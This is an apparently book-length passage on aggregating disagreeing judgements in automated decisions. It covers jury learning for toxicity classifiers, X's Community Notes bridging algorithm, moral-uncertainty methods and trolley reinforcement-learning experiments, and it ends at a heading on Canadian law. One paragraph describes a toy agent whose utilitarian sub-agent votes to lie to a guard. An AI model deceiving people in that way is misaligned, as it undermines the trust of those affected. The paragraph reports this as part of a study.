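Call screeners in Allegheny County disagreed about how to treat families, and the county let whoever handled the report decide. Social media companies face disagreement about speech in far more cases than any staff could read, so they use classifiers. These are models that sort comments into categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic", and the companies train them on examples labelled by paid annotators. The classifiers' output helps determine which comments the companies remove, which affects both the people who write the comments and the people they are about.

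*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses a public dataset in which 17,280 annotators rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five annotators rating each comment. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, annotators disagree with each other 35.9 per cent of the time.

Developers usually settle these disagreements by majority vote before they train the classifier. If three annotators find a comment harmless and two find it toxic, the training data record only "not toxic". Suppose an insult offends everyone in a group that makes up a tenth of the annotators, and nobody else. With five annotators drawn at random, that group will form a majority less than 1 per cent of the time, so the classifier will learn that the insult is harmless. The usual test scores hide the problem because they come from the same majority labels. Gordon and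 colleagues cite earlier work in which a toxicity classifier scored 0.95 on a common measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but 0.73 once the researchers took minority labels into account.

### How a jury of models reaches a verdict

Jury learning keeps each annotator's ratings separate. Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how a given annotator would rate a comment, much as a streaming service predicts whether a subscriber will like a film. The model uses the comment's text, the annotator's identity, and self-reported characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation. Most annotators had rated only about 20 comments, so the model fills the gaps with ratings from similar people, while still learning how each annotator differs from others in the same groups.

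The operator then chooses the makeup of a jury of, say, twelve, either by naming individual annotators or by reserving seats for people with certain characteristics. The software randomly draws annotators who meet these requirements, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries and takes the median of their averages as the verdict, so that an unusual draw or a few badly predicted jurors make little difference. It also reports how many of the juries would have reached the opposite decision.

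Suppose a comment insults Black people in coded language, and the model predicts an average rating of 2.0 from Black annotators and 0.6 from everyone else. With three Black jurors out of twelve, the average is (3 × 2.0 + 9 × 0.6)/12 = 0.95, just below the threshold for toxic. With four, it is 1.07, and the comment counts as toxic. The software can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision, which shows an operator how much the decision depends on the choice of jurors. An operator can also vary the jury by subject, for example by adding women when a comment is about women's rights.

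### How accurate the juries were, and what they changed

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 comments held out of training. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. A version that was given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The standard classifier was least accurate for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning cut to 0.65.

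An error of 0.61 is still large when the line between toxic and not toxic is at 1. Averaging helps because some of the errors cancel out. For 550 comments that ten people had rated, the model's prediction of the group's average rating was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

To find out what juries people would choose, the researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design one for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the juries. The annotators who labelled the original dataset were 74 per cent white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. On average, these juries reversed 13.6 per cent of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that the annotators had disagreed about more than usual.

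Some of those reversals may not have come from the choice of jurors, because the researchers compared the juries with the standard classifier, which also predicts individuals less accurately. A jury-learning model with seats that matched the original annotators would have been a better comparison. The study also wasn't run on a live platform, so it doesn't show whether users would have found the new decisions fairer.

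### Objections to choosing a jury

An operator can stack the jury, for example by choosing annotators who rarely object to anything so that the platform removes very little. Gordon and colleagues accept that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, but reply that a standard classifier also reflects a particular group of people, whom the operator may never have considered. They want operators to publish the composition of their juries, let affected people object to it, and open the software so that anyone can try a different jury. I find this a persuasive case for making the choice visible, but an operator could still keep its jury despite the objections.

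Reserving seats by race or gender can also imply that everyone in a group thinks alike. Modelling each juror individually reduces this problem, and the software shows how each juror compares with the rest of their group. But a random draw of Black jurors represents the Black annotators in the dataset, who may differ from a platform's Black users.

Unlike jurors in a courtroom, predicted jurors cannot hear evidence, ask what a phrase meant in context or change each other's minds. An annotator who rated 20 comments for pay might also contribute to millions of verdicts without knowing it. By contrast, in Pittsburgh's food donation project, where models of individuals also voted, many participants had examined their models and chosen which one would represent them. To build juries, companies may also need to store sensitive facts about annotators, such as their sexual orientation, which could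 leak.

Gordon and colleagues also worry that platforms will use juries to avoid taking a position, and insist that the organisation remains responsible for every decision. This seems right, since the organisation chose the jurors, the threshold and the action that follows a verdict.

### How Community Notes looks for agreement

X, formerly Twitter, uses a different approach in its Community Notes programme to decide when to add a correction to a post. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and others rate the notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Researchers call this bridging-based ranking.

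The programme began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first a note needed "helpful" ratings from 84 per cent of its raters, so a large or well-organised political camp could push its own notes through. X replaced that rule in February 2022. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the new one, which predicts each rating as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

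Here "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, with "somewhat helpful" in between. The global mean μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and the rater term *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is compared with others. The viewpoint factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The software has no data on anyone's politics and infers the scale from who has agreed with whom. The note term *i*ₙ is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it as the note's score.

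The software looks for the values that minimise

sum of (actual − predicted)² + 0.15 × (μ² + *i*ᵤ² + *i*ₙ²) + 0.03 × (*f*ᵤ² + *f*ₙ²)

with the penalties added up over all raters and notes. The penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on the viewpoint factors. Whenever a shared viewpoint could explain why people liked a note, the software therefore gives most of the credit to viewpoint.

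Suppose every rater has a starting point, μ + *i*ᵤ, of 0.3 and a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. A "helpful" rating is then 0.7 above the starting point. If only raters at +1 have rated a note, and all of them found it helpful, *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ has to account for that 0.7. The split with the smallest penalty makes *f*ₙ five times as large as *i*ₙ, so the note term *i*ₙ is at most 0.7/6, or about 0.12, no matter how many such raters there are. If both sides approve, a viewpoint factor would improve the prediction for one side and worsen it for the other, so the note term has to account for the approval.

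The exact scores also depend on the number of ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the current penalty has the same effect as about nine extra ratings that pull the note term towards zero. If we apply that penalty and hold the raters' own values fixed, three notes would score as follows.

| Ratings | Share "helpful" | Note term | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
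| 20 from one side, all helpful | 100% | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 10 from each side, all helpful | 100% | 0.48 | 0 |
| 60 helpful from one side, 10 not helpful from the other | 86% | 0.17 | 0.51 |

X's core rule requires a note term of at least 0.40, the same threshold as in 2022, and a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5. Of the three notes, only the one with support from both sides qualifies. The original 84 per cent rule would have accepted all three.

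Notes must also meet other conditions, including minimum numbers of ratings. X holds a note briefly before showing it, keeps recalculating its status, and locks that status when the note is two weeks old. Since late 2025, X has also been able to use a second scoring model to publish notes with fewer ratings, after the core model has had time to assess them.

Because of the penalty, whether a note passes the threshold depends partly on how many people rate it. In the example, five approvals from each side give a note term of 0.37, which is too low, while six from each side give 0.401, which is enough. If a thirteenth rater with a neutral viewpoint and a generous starting point of 0.8 then rates the note helpful, the note term drops to 0.391, because the approval is weaker than the software predicts for a successful note. Laprevotte found that about a third of the unpublished notes that failed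 only on the note term would have passed if they had received enough further ratings of the same quality. Many never receive them because raters have moved on to other posts.

### What the notes achieve

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the notes in surveys. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the bridging method were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes that met the 84 per cent rule, the reduction was 22 per cent. The researchers used that survey to choose among several methods, so the 41 per cent figure probably overstates the effect of the one they chose. In a new survey the following April, the reduction was about 26 per cent. People also found notes chosen by bridging more helpful than those chosen by the older methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

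Notes also reduce sharing once they appear. When Twitter showed notes to a random group of users, those users were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost the posts. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a displayed note cut the spread of a misleading post by 62 per cent on average. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that notes cut reposts by about 46 per cent after they appeared, but by only about 11 per cent over the whole life of the post, which suggests that roughly three quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared. Chuai and colleagues calculated that notes would have cut total reposts by 53 per cent if they had all appeared within two hours.

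In practice they take much longer. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) cites an average delay of 26 hours, while a post typically gets half its reposts in about six hours. The paper also reports that only about 13 per cent of posts with a proposed note ever display one. X published 91,670 (10.7 per cent) of the 857,256 notes that Laprevotte counted from November 2025 to August 2026.

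The notes that do appear seem to be accurate, at least where experts have checked. In one study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, 97 per cent were entirely accurate. But the rule measures agreement, not truth, and the two are most likely to differ where a whole camp believes something false. Bertani and colleagues point out that more polarising posts also appear less likely to get a note that both sides support. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes claims of rigged American elections as an article of faith for many of Donald Trump's supporters. If raters who believe such a claim reject every correction, no correction will pass, however well sourced.

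To see whether the rule change affected the volunteers, Bertani and colleagues also compared the months before and after February 2022. Raters and notes were less clearly split into two opposing camps afterwards. Ratings became more negative overall, but less divided along partisan lines. Independent evaluators found notes from the later period somewhat more helpful, but with 80 notes from each period, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The programme was also growing at the time, so the new rule may not be the only cause of the weaker divide.

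### Meta's version, and notes by AI

Meta stopped paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and in 2025 began using notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, building on X's published algorithm. Meta says in *Community Notes* that it does not think it should be the arbiter of truth. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, issued an opinion on the system. According to Laprevotte's summary, the opinion found that 6 per cent of proposed notes had reached the public and that the system was too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to extend to more countries. Six months later, Meta started testing it in sixteen countries in Latin America.

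Meta announced at the time that the programme had 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is 0.036 published notes per contributor and argues that little can be learned from the figures about whether notes work. A measure of coverage would be more useful. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that Instagram's notes covered 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

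X has tried to get more notes by letting AI write them. Since September 2025, X and outside developers have been able to run AI writers, while human volunteers still rate every note. The number of notes X shows each day has risen by 86 per cent since then. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that X's own AI writer produced 41 per cent of proposed notes in June 2026 and 52 per cent of those X showed. Its notes received only 22 per cent of all ratings, partly because the software withdraws notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after three ratings.

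AI writers can respond faster than humans and cover posts that humans have not. On 42 per cent of posts with a published note, no human had proposed one. But AI writers do little about subjects on which the two sides cannot agree, and may draw effort away from them. X's AI writer uses a model to predict whether a post will end up with a published note, and skips posts where this seems unlikely. In its largest feed of candidate posts, this filter dropped about a quarter of the posts on which human writers had succeeded in getting a note published. The model may give a post a low chance because few people will see it, but also because raters have disagreed about similar posts before.

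Using AI also gives X a larger role in a system that X presents as belonging to its users. DiResta, who built an AI writer for election rumours, points out that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Miller and colleagues answer that X's writer has no privileged access, that its code is public, and that volunteers still make the final decision. But volunteers can only choose among the notes they are shown, and a model trained on past ratings will tend to produce the kinds of notes earlier raters liked.

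### What each rule does when people disagree

Black annotators rate the comment discussed earlier at 2.0, and others rate it at 0.6. A jury always returns a verdict, and with these ratings one seat decides it. If X's raters were also divided mainly between Black users and others, a bridging rule that required both sides to find the comment toxic would lead to no action, however many Black users objected. When a comment targets one side, requiring the other side's agreement lets people whom the comment does not hurt block action against it.

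A veto does less damage when the action is adding a note, because the post stays up either way and readers can ignore the correction. Wojcik and colleagues chose to miss some good notes rather than show bad ones, since a few partisan notes could make half the readers stop trusting the programme. That is a reasonable argument for showing no note when opinion is split. Still, showing no note favours whoever posted first, and readers can't tell whether a note is missing because the post is accurate, because raters never saw a proposed note, or because they could not agree on one.

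Laprevotte proposes a way to publish more notes. X would publish a note if it had stronger support on both sides than at least five notes that X has already published. On past data, this would have added 35,945 notes. Raters randomly chosen by X found them helpful 86 per cent of the time, about the same as for the notes that only X's current system published. The proposal would also make it harder for hostile accounts to block a note but easier for them to promote one. In Laprevotte's tests, five accounts working together could get 18 per cent of the notes they targeted published, up from 4 per cent.

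Bridging also requires choosing whose ratings count, though this choice is less visible than the selection of a jury. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, X excluded raters whose early ratings matched the eventual result less than 66 per cent of the time. Together with a similar test for people who wrote notes, this removed about half of all raters. The filter keeps out vandals and careless raters, but it can also exclude people who sincerely and regularly disagree with the consensus.

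The single viewpoint scale is another such choice. Wojcik and colleagues found that a second scale barely improved their predictions, though they expected to add more scales as the programme grew. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits two scales to data from June 2026 and finds that the note term still accounts for most of the separation between published and rejected notes. That suggests the simplification rarely changes the result, but a small group can lose out without affecting such averages. Suppose 100 people rate a note, 50 from each side, and the only objections come from six members of a religious minority, three on each side. With the same starting points as before, the note term is about 0.59 and X shows the note. A jury could reserve seats for that minority if the operator had asked annotators about their religion and thought the answer mattered.

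## An agent that is unsure which moral theory is right

Juries of models and bridging rules combine the judgements of people who disagree. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty start instead with one decision maker who knows the facts but not which moral view is correct. The caseworker with one rent grant left is in this position. She knows that household A is in more danger and that household B would benefit more, but she is unsure which to help.

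*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a person who is unsure which moral theory is right as dividing her credence among several theories. Credence is degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and her credences add up to 1. A theory can be a single consideration or a complete system, such as utilitarianism, which tells people to produce as much wellbeing as possible. Suppose the caseworker has a credence of 0.6 in "danger first" and 0.4 in "prevention", the view that the fund should prevent as many evictions as it can.

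The agent could act on the theory it finds most likely. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the result would depend on how finely the agent divides the theories. If it is 90 per cent sure of utilitarianism but spreads that confidence evenly over ten versions, it has only 9 per cent confidence in each. If it has the remaining 10 per cent in egoism, it would act on egoism. The rule also ignores how much is at stake according to each theory.

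### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

An option's choiceworthiness under a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to that theory. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, the caseworker multiplies an option's choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total.

| | Credence | Grant to A | Grant to B |
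|---|---|---|---|
| Danger first | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| Prevention | 0.4 | 0 | 5 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 0 | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 5 = 1.4 |

The caseworker thinks the danger-first theory is more likely to be right, but Household B gets the grant because much more is at stake according to the prevention theory. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend this rule for cases where it can be applied. The rule treats moral uncertainty the way decision theorists usually treat uncertainty about facts.

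Sensitivity to stakes can go too far, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person. Someone with 1 per cent credence in it would have to count a drive that kills a thousand insects as equivalent to ten human deaths.

A deeper difficulty is that the units are arbitrary. If we divide all of the prevention theory's ratings by ten, its recommendations stay the same, just as a distance stays the same in miles or kilometres. But household B now scores 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.4, so A scores higher. B scores higher only if one unit on the prevention scale is worth more than 0.3 units on the danger-first scale, and neither theory specifies how to convert between the two scales.

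MacAskill and colleagues show how hard it can be to find a common scale for utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Suppose a drug would give a patient nine more years, and that prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the drug is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian scale and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian one. For a 64-year-old, its utilitarian value is still 9, but its prioritarian value is only √73 − √64, or about 0.54. Matching the scales on the younger patient makes one prioritarian unit equal to nine utilitarian units, while matching them on the older patient makes it equal to more than sixteen.

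### Putting theories on one scale

If theories have no common unit, a decision maker can still try to give each one influence in proportion to her credence in it. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating each theory's best option as equally good and each theory's worst option as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object with the case of Sophie, who has 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Lockhart's rule treats lying as being as bad on the absolutist theory as the ten billion agonised lives are on the utilitarian one, so it forbids the lie even though she has only 1 per cent credence in the absolutist theory.

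MacAskill and colleagues prefer to give every theory's ratings the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. The decision maker subtracts a theory's average rating from each of its ratings, then divides the results by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. This stops a theory that rates nearly every option at one of two extremes from dominating.

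In the caseworker's choice, normalising gives A a score of +1 and B a score of −1 under the danger-first theory, and the reverse under the prevention theory. Weighted by credence, A wins by 0.2 to −0.2, and it would still win if B's original score under the prevention theory had been 5,000. With only two options, normalising within a single decision always favours the theory with more credence, so the stakes again have no effect. They affect the result only if the decision maker measures the spread of scores across many decisions, and someone must then choose which decisions to include.

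The method's results also depend on how people list the options. In one example from MacAskill and colleagues, four options score 18, 16, 6 and 0 under one theory and 10, 4, 4 and 22 under another. Both sets of scores have a variance of 54. If someone notices two ways of carrying out the last option and lists it twice, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. Normalising then shrinks the scores of the second theory, which ranks that option highest, more than those of the first, though nothing of moral importance has changed. The proposed remedy is to give each option a size, so that splitting an option in two doesn't change its total weight, but someone still has to choose the sizes.

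Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* raises a more serious objection. Methods that avoid comparing theories, including variance normalisation, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series on every theory the agent considers possible. Suppose an agent divides its credence equally among three theories and faces three yes-or-no decisions. Each "yes" gains 1 on two of the theories and loses 3 on the remaining one, which is different each time. If the agent normalises each decision separately, "yes" wins by two to one every time. But three "yes" answers total 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 on each theory, so answering "no" all three times would have been better on every theory. The agent can avoid this mistake by normalising over all three decisions together, but only if it knows in advance what they will be.

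Ranking the theories also avoids the need for an exchange rate between them. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), a planner can rank one theory above another, so that anything at stake under the higher theory outweighs everything at stake under the lower one. The lower theory then only breaks ties, which seems too little influence for a theory in which the caseworker has a credence of 0.4.

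### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a person unsure about morality should imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide.

Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie she would enjoy most. She has 30 per cent credence in a view that counts vertebrates but not clams, which favours linguine with clams, and 10 per cent in a view that counts all animals, which favours lentil curry. The remaining 20 per cent is in a rule that forbids only pork. She would choose the pie if she followed the theory she finds most likely, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible (50 per cent). Newberry and Ord expect her parliament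 to choose the curry. Few delegates rank it first, but none strongly objects to it, whereas 60 of the 100 strongly oppose the pie.

To encourage such compromises, Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should expect the winner to be chosen by a lottery in which each option's chance equals its share of the vote. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain with a small minority, because any vote for an option the majority hates might decide the outcome. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. The delegates must not know this, which Newberry and Ord can stipulate because the delegates are imaginary.

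Votes in the parliament can still form a cycle. If three theories with equal credence rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Considering all of life's decisions at once would remove the problem, but nobody could do that. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call the parliament "extremely underspecified" and replace voting with a version of the Nash bargaining solution. In its standard form, this solution picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. Their model is more precise, but its user has to decide what "without a deal" means for moral theories that guide the same person.

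A decision maker can also divide some resources instead of choosing. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who split their money among charities in proportion to their credence in the theories that recommend each one. The housing office could likewise award 120 of its 200 grants based on danger and 80 based on prevention. This needs no exchange rate, but it doesn't help when only one household can get a grant.

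### The trolley experiments

Ecoffet and Lehman implemented these ideas in software in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Ecoffet and Lehman gave their program two sources of reward. The utilitarian reward counts everyone harmed, while the deontological reward, which is based on rules about what an agent may do, counts only harm that the agent itself causes.

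The agent moves on a small grid. A runaway trolley is heading for X people, with X between 1 and 10, and the agent can stand on a switch to divert it to a side track, where it hits one person. Under utilitarianism, switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under deontology, the scores are −1 and 0. With these scores and X equal to 5, an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness switches whenever its credence in utilitarianism is above 20 per cent. If we multiply the deontological scores by ten, the threshold rises to 71 per cent.

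Nash voting avoids this dependence on scale. Each theory has its own sub-agent with a fixed budget of votes, which it can spend for or against any action at each step. The program multiplies each sub-agent's votes by the credence in its theory, carries out the action with the highest total, and deducts the votes spent. The sub-agents learn by competing, each trying to get the best result according to its own theory. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

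Ecoffet and Lehman compared this with variance voting, in which sub-agents cannot vote tactically because the program calculates the votes from each theory's actual ratings. It normalises the ratings by their average variance over the situations the agent meets. Because X changes between those situations, the stakes still affect the votes.

| Test | Available actions | Nash voting | Variance voting |
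|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Do nothing and hit X people, or switch and hit one | Follows the theory with more credence, whatever X is | Switches more readily as X grows |
| Double | Do nothing and hit X, switch and hit two, or push a large man in front of the trolley | Does nothing or pushes, and practically never switches | Switches when the credences are fairly close |
| Doomsday | The classic actions, plus one that both theories rate far worse | Ignores the extra action | Often does nothing where it would otherwise have switched |

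Nash voting fails the classic test because a sub-agent that faces only one decision has no reason to save votes, so it spends its whole budget whether nine lives depend on the result or none. When the agent had to make two trolley decisions in a row on one budget, without knowing how many people the second would threaten, sub-agents saved votes if the first decision mattered little, and the stakes began to affect the vote.

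In the double test, switching is the obvious compromise. It scores −1 under deontology, far better than the −4 for pushing the man, and −2 under utilitarianism, only slightly worse than the −1 for pushing. But the sub-agent with more credence can always get its first choice, so it has no need to compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman got occasional compromises by training the sub-agents against opponents whose aims varied, which made tactical voting harder.

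Variance voting passes the first two tests but fails the third. The doomsday action spreads out the utilitarian ratings much more than the deontological ones, so normalising shrinks the utilitarian preference for switching. If X is 5 and we normalise within that one decision, the agent switches only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50 per cent when doomsday is unavailable, and above about 89 per cent when it is available. Deleting an action that both theories reject would work here, but not if a third theory with a tiny credence favoured it. Given Arrow's theorem, some failure of this kind may be unavoidable.

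Choosing a theory by lottery can lead to disaster. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that an agent that draws lots at every step will eventually press a doomsday button if a theory with even 0.1 per cent credence favours pressing it. The chance that it has done so after 1,000 draws is 63 per cent.

In another test, the figure had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. With a common training method called Q-learning, the utilitarian sub-agent voted for the lie on the assumption that it would also control the next step, but it then lost the vote on pushing the man. The figure had lied without pushing him, which is worse than doing nothing under the deontological theory and no better under the utilitarian one. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by training each sub-agent to predict what the whole system would do next. Any operator that settles value conflicts one stage at a time could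 face the same problem.

These are demonstrations on toy problems, with one training run per variant. When Nash voting did not converge, the researchers picked the result they judged to best represent the equilibrium.

### From one agent to a community

An operator might replace theories with people. If 60 per cent of tenants favour putting danger first, the operator could set that view's credence at 0.6 and run the same calculation. Ecoffet and Lehman allow credences to come from a survey of stakeholders, and compare a credence to the share of "an imagined electorate". *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) explicitly uses credences to represent the proportion of people who support each theory. The *Moral Uncertainty* page of the AI Safety Book, a textbook, suggests a simulated parliament of "important moral views or stakeholders", as if the two were interchangeable.

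An operator's credence in a theory should not simply be the share of people who support it, because a credence measures how likely the theory is to be right. Suppose 100 tenants each judge independently whether danger should come first, each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, and the operator starts with a credence of 50 per cent. If 60 of them favour danger first, the odds in its favour are (0.55/0.45)²⁰, or about 55 to 1, and the operator's credence should rise to 98 per cent. Now suppose the 60 were all repeating one newspaper and the other 40 were all repeating another that is just as reliable. The two newspapers would cancel out, so the operator's credence should stay at 50 per cent, even though 60 per cent of the tenants still favour danger first.

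Robinson (2021), in *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence*, separates political solutions to moral disagreement, which aim for a fair compromise, from epistemic solutions, which aim for moral truth. Under an epistemic solution, an operator with 98 per cent credence in danger first could reasonably give the prevention theory almost no weight, but giving 40 tenants almost no weight would not be a fair compromise. A later article of the same title, Robinson (2023), adds solutions that apply a moral theory directly, largely without regard to who disagrees with whom.

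MacAskill and colleagues note that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. Tenants who lose every decision for a year may well have a legitimate complaint, which isn't true of a theory such as prevention. An agent should also change its credences when it hears a good argument, whereas a group of tenants should not lose votes because an official found the other side's case more persuasive. Telling delegates that a lottery will decide when it won't, as the moral parliament does, would be fraud in a real parliament.

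Szabo and Modgil's own proposal shows what can go wrong. They imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either an unconscious patient or a store of scarce insulin. The robot gives utilitarianism less weight when it rates saving the insulin, because it has little time to predict the consequences. If it starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, and discounts utilitarianism to a tenth of its credence, the weights for that option become 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for deontology.

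But once weights differ between options, the robot can choose an option that every theory rates lower. In one of Szabo and Modgil's examples, one theory rates the insulin room at 1 and the patient's room at 0, while another rates them at 4 and 3. The insulin room scores 2.2 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but the patient's room scores 2.61 with weights of 0.13 and 0.87, so the robot goes to the patient's room. Szabo and Modgil consider this a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total, and not necessarily a fault. But if the weights represent how many people hold each theory, the robot went to the patient's room when everyone preferred the insulin room. Discounting a theory's weight because of a poor forecast also seems wrong. A poor forecast is empirical uncertainty, which should change the estimated benefit of saving the insulin, and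 it gives no reason to think fewer people are utilitarians.

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three common ways of aligning AI with human values: crowdsourcing, training on human ratings, and training on written principles. According to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), a summary of their paper by the research group MINT, they concluded that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to think the system's answers are correct, or enough political legitimacy to impose them.

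### Asking people to decide

When moral theories disagree sharply, a system can stop and ask a person. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes systems that, when they cannot resolve a conflict, hand it to people, who settle the trade-off or revise the priorities. Chang's recruitment project would do something similar with hard choices between candidates.

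A useful test for when the system should ask a person is whether the decision would change under other reasonable credences and scales. The size of the gap between two theories' ratings won't work as a test because it depends on the units. In the caseworker's example, B wins if a unit of prevention is worth more than 0.3 units of danger first. The software can go ahead if everyone in the housing office puts the figure well above 0.3, but a person should decide if their estimates fall on both sides.

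Referring applications to staff takes time. If the software referred 150 of the month's 1,000 applications and each took 20 minutes, staff would need 50 hours. Landlords' deadlines keep running while households wait, so the delay alone can determine the outcome. In an emergency like the trolley problem, there is no time to ask anyone.

Deferring doesn't remove the uncertainty either. The caseworker has no better information than the software about which theory is right, although she may know facts that it lacks, and she can give reasons and answer for the result. As with overrides in Allegheny County, the result may depend on the values of whoever is on duty. When the same conflict keeps recurring, referring the question once to a body with authority to set a rule would take less work and produce more consistent decisions.

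### Negotiating while the system runs

Some engineers want software to work out a compromise on the spot. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that guides people around a shopping centre. The robot is taking Alice, who has a small child and is in a hurry, to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the pharmacy. Each user has filled in a profile that rates how much priority various people should get, from 1 to 5.

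| Who should get priority | Alice's rating | Bob's rating |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| People in a hurry | 3 | 3 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |

The robot negotiates with itself on behalf of both users. It makes an offer for one of them, revealing one more of that person's circumstances each round, and scores it using the other user's ratings. The offer succeeds if it scores higher than the other user's full claim under the same ratings. If the robot first reveals that Alice has a child, Bob's ratings give her 5 points and give him 4 for his age, so her offer succeeds and the robot continues to the bathroom. If no offer succeeds, the robot falls back on a fixed rule such as first come, first served. In simulation it answered within 1.5 seconds, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users.

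Users can agree only if at least one of them rates somebody else's needs above their own. If Bob gives elderly people a 5 and everyone else a 1, no single circumstance of Alice's can outweigh his claim, and if most users do the same, the fixed rule will decide most cases. Reichert and colleagues assume that users cooperate. They propose checking some claimed emergencies, for example by scanning a boarding pass at an airport, but such checks can't detect selfish ratings. The method also adds ratings together, so two minor circumstances can outweigh a serious one.

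In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the robot, set out a wider research agenda. They separate "hard ethics", the law and safety rules that the system may never trade away, from "soft ethics", the choices that remain within those limits. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation rules are fixed, but the balance between good data, undisturbed wildlife and the privacy of people living nearby may change with the season and the place. Designers would therefore specify in advance how the drone gathers, updates and applies people's preferences, but leave the preferences open.

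Autili and colleagues do not offer a working system, and they leave open, among other questions, how to include people who are affected but do not take part. The shopping-centre robot negotiates only for registered customers with profiles, but people who live under the drone's flight path may never have registered.

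## Canadian, European and South African law: what operators owe the people affected

People who never signed up for an automated decision system may still have legal claims against its operator. A law can require the operator to assess how the system might affect them, to explain a decision, or to have a person review it. Most of these duties help expose value conflicts, but far fewer give the affected community a say in resolving them, and fewer still can stop a system.

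### Canada's questionnaire

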